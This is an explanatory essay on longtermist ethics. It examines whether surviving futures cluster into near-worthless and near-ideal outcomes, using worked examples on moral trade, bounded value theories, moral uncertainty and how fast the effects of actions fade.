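Here x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral ends. The function f is strictly concave, so each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the one before, while g is roughly linear, so each extra dollar for moral ends adds about the same amount. Once she has bought enough for herself, she does better by her own standards to spend the rest on moral ends.

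For example, suppose f(x) = 100√x and g(y) = 0.1y. A dollar spent on moral ends always adds 0.1 units of satisfaction. Another dollar spent on herself adds about 50/√x units, which falls to 0.1 when x reaches 250,000. So she spends her first $250,000 on herself and everything beyond that on moral ends.

| Her wealth | Spent on herself | Share spent on moral ends |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% |
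| $1 million | $250,000 | 75% |
| $1 billion | $250,000 | 99.975% |

If she cared only a tenth as much about moral ends, she would keep the first $25 million but still give away 97.5 per cent of a billion. Forethought expects that after advanced AI is developed, the people who decide how society uses its resources could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Then even a weak desire to do good might determine what happens to most of the universe.

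But some selfish desires may be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. All the extra money goes to whichever linear desire is strongest. If the woman in the example got 0.11 units of satisfaction from each dollar spent on making copies of herself, she would spend nothing on moral ends, however rich she became.

*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that selfish desires can have no collective limit even when each person's desire does. A person who wants to be richer than everyone else has no further use for money once she is comfortably ahead, but if many people want this, they can go on trying to outspend one another for ever. People who do spend their fortunes on moral ends may have the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a god who doesn't exist.

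Billionaires offer some evidence of how people use money they can't easily spend on themselves. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. A real return of 5 per cent would bring in $800 billion a year, but they give away about $50 billion, or around 6 per cent of that income. Forethought says this is weak evidence about the far future, but it doesn't fit the table above. Deciding how to distribute distant galaxies may also be different. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor observe that people will never visit most of these places, so they will benefit from deciding what happens there mainly in moral or ideological ways.

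### Wanting to do right, whatever that turns out to be

One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's article thought that people with moral aims might converge after all. The reply depends on a distinction philosophers make between two ways of wanting to do good. Someone who wants the good *de re* may want to help chickens and believe that this is right, but she would keep helping them even if she learned that something else would be better. Someone who wants the good *de dicto* wants to do whatever is right, so she helps chickens only because she currently thinks that is right, and would change her plans if she changed her mind.

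People who want to do whatever is right have a reason to learn from one another. The reader appealed to agreement theorems, which show that under certain conditions, people who share their information should come to assign the same probabilities. If this also works for moral theories, people will come to have similar views about which outcomes are probably best, and will bring about similar futures. The argument wouldn't work for two people if one simply wants to help chickens and the other simply wants to help cows, because neither would be making a mistake that evidence could correct.

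The best-known agreement theorem assumes that people start with the same prior probabilities, and people who disagree about ethics may not. It is also unclear how many people want the good *de dicto*, meaning that they want whatever is in fact good, even if it differs from what they now value. Forethought observes that people generally don't act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

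Even if people did converge in this way, they could converge on a mistake. Surviving futures would then be very similar, as Dichotomy requires, but they might be worth very little. In that case they would belong in the lower cluster with extinction, and preventing extinction would achieve almost nothing unless people also addressed the mistake.

### Dividing the resources

The division of resources between groups threatens Dichotomy more directly, because it can produce futures of intermediate value even if some people do everything right. Suppose the best use of a star system is thousands of times better than an ordinary one. If groups with good values control 30 per cent of the available resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 units out of 100, rising to about 60 if they control 60 per cent. A strong pull towards the best society wouldn't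 change this if it affected only some of the groups. Individuals may also split their own resources between selfish projects and good ones.

Increasing the better groups' share from 30 to 31 per cent adds about 1 unit if humanity survives. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds only 0.3 units, because the future it saves is worth only 30. If survival is nearly certain, the increase in share is therefore worth about as much as cutting the risk by 3.3 percentage points. With only an 80 per cent chance of survival, the equivalent cut is about 2.7 points.

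Few people would call a fall from 31 to 30 per cent an existential catastrophe, so a rise from 30 to 31 per cent has no existential impact. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of making better moral views slightly more common by the time people begin to settle space. The benefit is permanent only on the further assumption that groups keep the territory they first acquire.

The reader who defended convergence also thought that dividing resources might support Dichotomy. If there were a vast number of groups, some would use their resources well and others badly, and the total value would depend on the average. That average would be smooth and hard to influence, so avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. The reader accepted that the objection to Dichotomy was stronger if there were only a few groups.

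Suppose the best future is worth 100 units, and each group has an independent 30 per cent chance of using its resources in the best way. The share of resources used well has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points if there are ten groups of equal size, but only about 0.05 points if there are a million. With a million groups, nearly all futures in which civilisation survives are therefore worth almost exactly 30 units, and persuading one group to use its resources well would add at most a ten-thousandth of a unit.

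But the groups may not be independent. If they all consulted similar AI advisers, or if people had settled the rules for claiming territory before the groups formed, one decision could affect every group. An action that raised each group's chance of using its resources well from 30 to 31 per cent would add 1 unit whether there were ten groups or a million. Having many groups makes the outcome depend less on luck, but people could still change it beforehand.

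### Trade between moral views

A divided world could still be close to ideal if its groups traded. In moral trade, people exchange things because they think the result will make the world better. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved. Superintelligent negotiators could find many more such bargains and might be able to enforce them.

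The gains from trade could be enormous if some people's moral aims are easy to satisfy. Suppose most people want a peaceful, happy civilisation and would gain little from making it larger, while a small minority of utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade is a more likely route to a nearly ideal future than widespread agreement about what is good.

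If trade worked this well, it would help Bostrom's case, because surviving futures could reach the upper cluster even if people still disagreed. Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible. Sometimes they can use the same resources for both purposes, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom build a society with both. But two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though their aims look similar.

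For views of this sort, the share of resources a group controls before trading matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited desires as among people in general. If 1 person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of the people competing for most of the universe, and only some of those altruists would have the correct moral view.

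Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor argue that another kind of trade might work better in these cases. In this trade, people agree to produce what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. As far as the three know, the economist Milton Friedman was the first to notice that people might all gain by paying for such goods together, even though none of them would pay alone. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values copies of herself 1,000 times as much as a shared good, such as a civilisation of flourishing people, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, each uses her galaxy to make copies of herself. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it rather than one galaxy of her own copies.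 She values each of those galaxies a thousandth as much, so she is 1,000 times better off by her own standards.

Forethought gives a larger example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion, in which each person values copies of herself 5 billion times as much as the shared good. A single ruler with these preferences would spend $400 on ordinary consumption and the rest on copies. If the people divided the money equally but didn't cooperate, they would spend $4 trillion on ordinary consumption and $96 trillion on copies. If they all cooperated, they would spend $99 trillion on the shared good.

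This example doesn't fit Dichotomy, because results between almost nothing and almost everything are possible. With the same preferences, if only 6 billion of the 10 billion people cooperated, they would spend about $58 trillion on the shared good. Even the difference between the extreme cases would come from how people had organised their society, not from extinction. If a permanent failure to cooperate lost nearly all the value of the future, it would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and someone following Maxipok would have a strong reason to work on tax systems.

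Cooperation would be difficult because each person would do best if everyone else paid for the shared good while she kept making copies of herself. She might even alter her own mind to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody could expect her to contribute. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people, rather than relying on voluntary contracts. Their result also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes, however much good the money would do. If people in the future did the same, cooperation would make the shared good cheaper without making them spend more on it.

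Bargaining also lets people make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose people use 90 per cent of all resources in the best way and 2 per cent to carry out threats, and each unit used for threats does 20 times as much harm as a unit used in the best way does good. The future is then worth 90 − 40 = 50 units rather than 90. A society that could prevent threats would be much better than one that couldn't, even if both survived with almost the same resources.

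Trade may also fail if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority votes to ban something that only a minority considers important. The voting rules could therefore matter as much as the voters' values. People might be able to improve those rules without reducing the risk of extinction.

MacAskill's changing estimates show how uncertain this is. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10 per cent, but after studying them further he lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

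Someone who expects little agreement might conclude that she should seize as much power as possible to promote her own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought compare the likely gain from doing so with the gain from making survival more likely. Suppose she has a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to her if she had all the power. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise that to about a millionth. But if people, and perhaps even aliens and AI systems, tend to converge on the same values, civilisation might have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future might be worth 10 per cent of the best if it did. Raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would then add as much value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person could raise it by more than that over a career. They therefore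 give the possibility of broad convergence more weight when deciding what to do than its probability alone would justify.

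## Does the nature of value make futures all or nothing?

Surviving futures could divide sharply into good and worthless ones even if people never agree about morality. If a modest, happy civilisation is already nearly as good as anything could be, most societies that survive would end up nearly that good without aiming for it. If instead one way of using resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, a society that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant its members found their lives.

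*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts neither idea as a defence of Dichotomy, the claim that futures cluster near zero and at some high value. The two ideas are hard to combine, since the first implies that a nearly ideal future is easy to reach and the second implies that it is very hard.

### A limit on how good things can be

Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing. A bounded version of their theory puts the sum through a function that flattens out:

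V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)).

Here vᵢ(o) is person i's wellbeing in outcome o, or zero if she never exists in it. The function f always rises but never passes some upper limit.

The idea appeals to people because of cases like the article's "Common-sense utopia". In this future, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Few people would give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But a total utilitarian should take that gamble if the better future is more than a thousand times as large.

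To see how a limit changes the answer, let S be total wellbeing, measured in common-sense utopias, and let f(S) = 100 × S/(S + 1) for S ≥ 0.

| Common-sense utopias | Value |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 |
| 10²² | almost exactly 100 |

A single utopia is worth half as much as the best future imaginable, so nobody should risk it for a 0.1 per cent chance of 10²² utopias. If most surviving civilisations would grow to at least ten utopias' worth of wellbeing, nearly all futures would be worth either nothing or more than 90 per cent as much as the best one imaginable, as Dichotomy requires.

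An upper limit on value also solves the puzzle of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. A prize of 2 units has a probability of one half, and a prize of 4 has a probability of one quarter. Each possible prize adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite and the player should pay any price to play. If value has an upper limit, larger prizes soon stop being worth much more than smaller ones, and the game is worth only a modest sum.

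### Flaws that nobody would notice

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that a rich, free and happy society would automatically be close to ideal. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it counts very few. More exactly, a view is fussy if it implies that fewer than about 1 per cent of surviving futures would achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one, assuming people try no harder than they do now to find out what is best and bring it about.

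A society can be deeply flawed without its members noticing. Most people since the invention of farming have lived among slavery, the subjugation of women or other serious wrongs, which often didn't seem wrong at the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral views condemn the present world too, for very different reasons. Environmentalists object to the destruction of species, opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about all nations object to millions of children dying of preventable diseases.

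Future societies may face choices with no safe option, such as how to treat digital minds. Owning them as people now own software may wrong an enormous number of beings. But if digital minds can vote, they may multiply so fast that they soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Society could make either mistake while everyone in power remained content.

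The essay models this by multiplying factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one low score makes the whole result low. The scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the product averages about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

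This model counts against an easy utopia, but it doesn't produce two clusters either. If 0.48 is the standard for the best future, about 81 per cent of futures score less than a tenth of that. Nearly all the rest lie between a tenth and nine-tenths, with no second peak at the top. Assuming that the factors are independent also makes the model more pessimistic than it might be. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better choices about other things, so high scores would tend to occur together.

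### Where the limit would have to be

Dichotomy holds only if the limit on value lies within a fairly narrow range. The limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. But if it is so low that the world has already reached 99 units out of 100, the future can add only one more, and there is little reason to prioritise the far future.

The example above also assumed that nobody else exists. Suppose people must choose between one common-sense utopia for certain and a 10 per cent chance of a billion of them. In an otherwise empty universe, the certain utopia is worth 50 and the gamble 10. Now suppose distant aliens already enjoy as much wellbeing as a trillion utopias. Either choice adds very little to a total value already near 100, but the gamble adds about 100 million times as much as the certain utopia. Whether people on Earth should gamble therefore depends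 on the wellbeing of aliens they'll never meet, which *Beyond Existential Risk* finds absurd.

Philosophers call a theory separable if people can ignore anyone their choice doesn't affect. Adding the same bystanders Z to populations X and Y then never changes which is better. The bounded theory is separable when outcomes are certain, because f always rises with total wellbeing, but not when people have to compare gambles.

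The aliens also undermine the case for Dichotomy. If there are a trillion utopias already, a billion more add almost exactly a billion times as much value as one, so a single utopia is far from the best humanity could do. Over such a small part of the curve, f is nearly a straight line, so someone who accepts the limit should act much like someone who doesn't.

This result depends on the curve, however. If f(S) = 100 × (1 − e⁻ˢ), the aliens shrink the value of everything humanity might add by the same proportion. In an empty universe, the certain utopia is worth 63 and the gamble 10, and the ratio stays the same in a crowded one. This curve avoids both objections, but it has a serious drawback. If one miserable civilisation has a total wellbeing of −1, ten are about 12,800 times as bad.

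Bystanders also matter in theories that aren't bounded. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that several theories that don't simply add up value behave like ones that do when there are enough bystanders. These include average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing.

In their example, ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or create any number of new people at 1.5. An average utilitarian prefers to raise them, because that brings the average to 2, while adding people always keeps it below 1.5. But suppose there are also 10¹⁵ bystanders with a wellbeing of 1. Raising the ten billion now increases the average by about 0.00001, while creating a trillion new people increases it by about 0.0005, or 50 times as much. The average utilitarian now values additional people almost as the total utilitarian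 does, but counts a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above the bystanders' average.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is at least much larger than the present human population, since the Earth alone has trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects. But the argument works only if the background is large compared with the populations at stake. They cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10³² century-long lives, which would probably outnumber all the animals that have ever lived on Earth. For choices on that scale, the argument therefore relies on life elsewhere in the universe.

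### Limiting only what humanity adds

Someone could avoid the problem of aliens by capping the value of the difference humanity makes, rather than the value of the universe. But they may then prefer a project that makes good outcomes less likely. Suppose the aliens' future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and humanity can choose between two projects.

| Project | Humanity adds if aliens are worth 0 | Humanity adds if aliens are worth 10 | Possible totals |
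|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bold | 20 | 2 | 20 or 12 |
| Steady | 11 | 9 | 11 or 19 |

The bold project is at least as likely as the steady one to reach any given total. Its worse result beats the steady project's worse result, and the same is true of their better results. But if we apply the first curve to what humanity adds, the steady project scores about 91 on average and the bold one about 81. Scoring the steady project higher violates stochastic dominance, which many philosophers consider a serious fault in any theory.

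A theory of this kind also has to combine good and bad things. If it applies a curve to each separately and then adds the results, a tiny amount of evil can spoil a vast utopia. In a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, with a single star system's worth of misery, the good things are worth almost exactly 100. If the theory treats good and bad alike, the misery is worth −50, which leaves a total of 50. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is about four-millionths of a cent.

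If the theory instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, a little misery does little harm. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced other galaxies of happiness, the whole would be no better than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future half as good as the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of theory probably is easygoing, but they find it implausible, partly because such a small change shouldn't matter so much.

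### If bad things have no limit

A limit on how good things can be is much easier to accept than a limit on how bad they can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. People could let this happen, or they could use a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly first or make the hell ten times as large. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of making things worse is below 10 per cent. That seems reasonable, but a theory with a low limit on badness implies that they should take much greater risks, because things could hardly get worse.

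But if goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, survival may not be worth having. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star has a value of 1, which is already close to the upper limit, while a hell of the same size has a value of −1 and gets worse in proportion to its size. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If every one of them supported such a hell, the future would be worth −10²², while the best future would still be worth only about 1. Any chance of the worst future greater than about one in 10²² would then make the expected value of survival negative, even if the best future were otherwise nearly certain.

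Nobody can be confident that the chance is so small. Someone who accepted this theory might conclude that one of the best things people could do is to bring about extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. (Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one way out, which is that aliens might settle the same stars if humans didn't, and might be more likely to fill them with misery.)

The limit was meant to keep tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dominating every decision, but on this version it does so only for good outcomes. Dichotomy also fails, because futures with vast suffering could have any value from just below zero to −10²². Making one of these futures less terrible could matter more than moving a future from extinction to utopia.

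### The best use of resources

The second defence of Dichotomy does not assume that value has a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. If valorium is vastly better than everything else, a society that fills the universe with it achieves so much value that any other society achieves close to nothing in comparison.

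The article calls this claim Extremity of the Best. The claim concerns the ways future societies are likely to use resources if humanity doesn't go extinct soon, excluding harmful uses and any that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as a use at the 99.9th percentile. It is that the remaining uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best uses, those within 10 per cent of the maximum.

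To judge whether the nature of value makes futures all or nothing, we need to compare the best uses of resources with the uses people are likely to choose. The likely uses are a minute and unusual fraction of all the possible ones, because societies don't arrange matter at random. Almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. So the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that almost anything a future society does with its resources will be worthless too.

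A better argument starts from what people are likely to aim for. The more efficiently a society produces one thing, the less of anything else it produces by accident. A society devoted to building monuments would turn nearly all its matter into monuments and leave hardly any for happy lives. Whether a society does well would therefore depend on whether it aims at the good. The argument is persuasive if the alternative to valorium is monuments, but less so if the alternative is a society of happy people with close friendships, who would be pursuing much of what most moral theories value, though perhaps inefficiently.

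Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* says that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, and notes that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all follow distributions with a few enormous values. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill also co-wrote, recommends agnosticism about Extremity of the Best, and Forethought's summary of that article says it "isn't obviously wrong, but we wouldn't bet on it". The two positions are compatible because *No Easy Eutopia* needs only a much weaker claim than Extremity of the Best. If the best uses of resources are ten times as good as ordinary ones, a society that uses its resources in ordinary ways achieves only 10 per cent of the possible value. That makes a great future hard to reach, but 10 per cent is far too much to count as nothing.

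Calling the distribution "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values are fairly common, is also not enough. In a log-normal distribution, a standard example, the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times the median if the logarithm of the values has a standard deviation of 1, and more than 10,000 times the median if the standard deviation is 3. The actual distribution must also allow for harmful uses and physical limits on what a unit of matter or energy can do.

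### How much better can an experience be?

Most of the evidence is about human experience, so it bears most directly on hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. If the bliss lasted five seconds, his comparison would make each second of it over 60 million times as good as a second of the life he would give up. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating.

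In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) looked for more systematic evidence. They hypothesise that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In a pilot survey, they asked 97 adults aged 21 to 64 to compare the most intense pleasure they could remember with the second most intense, and to do the same for pain. Over half rated the most intense experience at least twice as intense as the second. More than 85 per cent described a larger gap than their own 0-to-10 scores would imply, which suggests that the usual scale compresses differences between extreme experiences.

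Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this tentative support. Even if their hypothesis is right, a 100-fold difference between the mildest and most intense experiences is much smaller than a 1,000-fold difference between ordinary good uses of resources and the best. The survey also relied on memory and didn't measure how much energy or matter an intense experience requires. A mind capable of ten times the joy would be no more efficient if it needed ten times the resources.

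Research on the senses suggests the opposite. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. Perceptions of light, sound and weight roughly follow this law, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. But even if the law holds for each kind of pleasure, some kinds might be vastly better than others. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either may be far better than eating ice cream.

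The article also considers which of two options people would choose. The first is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best of your life so far. The second is a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years with no net wellbeing. Someone who maximises expected wellbeing should gamble if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as the best so far. Most people would probably refuse, though perhaps only because they dislike risk.

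A second choice removes the risk. The alternative to the ten excellent years is now three days of the best possible experience, followed by nearly ten years with no net wellbeing. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so each of the three days would have to be about 1,200 times as good as an excellent day for the two options to be equal. According to the article, the ten excellent years are better, or at least not clearly worse.

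People may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. In a few minutes, an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain anything comparable, which may explain why agony comes more easily than rapture. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joy as intense as the worst human pain.

Evidence is even harder to find if wellbeing involves more than pleasure. For example, if appreciating beauty is valuable in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is 1,000 times as good as enjoying a sunset. Variety may matter too. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that MacAskill has been developing a "saturation view" in population ethics, on which diversity has value in itself. If so, the best use of the universe may not be to fill it with copies of the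 single best thing.

Even if Extremity of the Best is true, groups that produce valorium might control only part of the universe, which would again give the future an intermediate value.

### What to do when unsure which theory is true

Since nobody knows which of these theories is right, people have to average over them. Suppose someone gives two theories equal credence. On the first, a future has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100. On the second, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The chance of a value between 10 and 90 is zero on the first theory and 80 per cent on the second, so it averages 40 per cent. Uncertainty about Dichotomy therefore seems to be enough to make it false of the probabilities people should use.

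The calculation assumes that 100 units represents the same amount of value on both theories. If the best future matters 1,000 times as much on the first theory as on the second, then on a common scale the first theory's futures are worth either 0 or 100,000, while the second's are all worth between 0 and 100. Nearly all the probability then falls on futures worth either close to zero or the maximum, so Dichotomy holds. Whether it holds therefore depends on how people compare the stakes across moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do that.

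*No Easy Eutopia* uses an example to show how much the exchange rate can matter. In it, someone gives equal credence to three theories. The first sets no limits on value, the second limits both how good and how bad things can be, and the third limits only how good they can be.

| Outcome | No limits | Limits both ways | Upper limit only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
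| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A simple average across the three theories gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53, so it is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories.

Suppose a safe policy gives a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious policy gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the average values are as follows. Units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

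| Difference on which the theories agree | Safe policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Set pair by pair | 167 | 1,667 |

The last row compares the theories two at a time. Suffering is plausibly equally bad on the theory with no limits and the one with only an upper limit, so we multiply the first theory's values by 10,000 to make their worst futures match. Good futures are plausibly equally valuable on the two theories with an upper limit, so their values stay as they are. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the theory with no limits and 1 on the others, which is why the ambitious policy scores so much higher.

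Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people might affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these methods, anyone who learned this and was deciding about projects of a fixed size should have cut the weight of the theory with no limits to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a theory on which scale matters should get less weight because the universe is bigger.

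They find it more plausible to compare the theories pair by pair, or to adjust them so that the value of the future varies by the same amount on each. On both methods, the best future matters more on the theory with no limits than on either of the others. Uncertainty therefore doesn't help the bounded defence of Dichotomy, because the theories that support it carry less weight in choices between good futures. But by their own calculations, equalising the variation slightly favours the safe policy, so even the two methods they prefer lead to different choices.

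Uncertainty can strengthen the case for Extremity of the Best. Suppose someone has 80 per cent credence that the best use of resources is 10 times as good as an ordinary one, and 20 per cent credence that it is 1,000 times as good. If an ordinary use is worth 1 on both theories, the best use is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 on average. If instead the best use is worth 1 on both theories, an ordinary one is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0802 on average, so the best is only about 12 times as good. Whether ordinary futures look nearly worthless therefore depends on which use is given the same value on both theories, even when the credences are the same.

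*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the first method has no natural stopping point. Someone who takes a factor of 1,000 seriously should also give some credence to factors of 100,000 and ten billion. The table shows how much each theory contributes to the average value of the best use if an ordinary use is worth 1.

| How many times better the best use is | Credence | Contribution to the average |
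|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 77.8% | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 20 million |

The theory the person finds least likely accounts for almost all of the average, and a still more extreme theory would outweigh it. As in the St Petersburg game, the total grows without limit. To prevent this, her credence would have to fall faster than the claimed factor rises, so that she was more than 100 times as confident in a factor of 1,000 as in one of 100,000. The article argues that nobody knows enough about value to justify such precise confidence, and concludes that a method with this consequence gives too much weight to extreme theories.

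## Can anything short of an existential catastrophe change the far future?

Maxipok could be right even if futures in which humanity survives differ widely in value. Suppose a fairer constitution makes life a little better, but its influence disappears within a few centuries. It then adds almost nothing to the value of a future that lasts millions of years, whereas extinction is permanent. If the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe fade like this, people can improve the far future only by reducing existential risk.

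*Beyond Existential Risk* treats "persistence scepticism" as a separate defence of Maxipok. This is the view that the effects of world wars, global dictatorships and changes in cultural values will all eventually fade, so only extinction makes a lasting difference.

### How fast effects fade

Suppose a reform is worth 1 unit in its first year, and its benefit then shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The total is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 units, however long civilisation lasts. If the benefit never shrinks, the total keeps growing for as long as civilisation lasts.

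| Benefit lost each year | Total over a million years | Total over a billion years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One millionth | about 632,000 | 1 million |
| None | 1 million | 1 billion |

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) lists four conditions for a valuable lasting change. The new state of the world must be better than the old one, people must be able to bring it about, and it must last. The old state must also have been likely to last if they had not intervened.

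The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a country that has adopted a reform has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of abolishing it, while a country without it has a 0.8 per cent chance each year of adopting it. The difference between their chances of having the reform shrinks by 1 per cent a year, mostly because people would probably have introduced it later anyway.

Effects might also last but be impossible to predict. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* calls this "washing out", and uses "rapid diminution" for effects that don't last. Other writers use "washing out" for both, because both shrink the expected difference between two choices as people look further ahead. Webb's *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021) points out that even an effect that seems to last forever may have only a finite expected value if predictability declines fast enough.

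Some evidence suggests that forecasting accuracy declines quickly. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts covering more than a century that could be used to measure long-range accuracy. He thinks the main obstacle to changing the far future is ignorance rather than lack of power. He argues that an ordinary person who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

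### Tarsney's model

To find out how much the effects of our actions can fade over time without undermining longtermism, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Pandemic research would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. In the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he calculates that the money would pay for two trillionths of humanity's working hours over those 1,000 years. He estimates that the research would raise the chance of survival by a hundredth of that fraction, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

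After the first thousand years, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if humanity had died out, so that a civilisation would have existed anyway. Tarsney calls both kinds of event exogenous nullifying events, and assumes that they happen at a constant rate, r. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney (2020) gives a detailed formula for the expected value of the research, which has the form

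p × ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, and v(t) is how much better it is for a civilisation to exist at time t than not to exist. The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then. The integral adds up the value over all later times.

If people stay on Earth and v is constant, the formula gives roughly p × v/r, so halving r doubles the value of the research. If they spread through space at a steady speed, the number of stars they can use grows roughly with the cube of time, so the total is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r then makes the research about 16 times as valuable.

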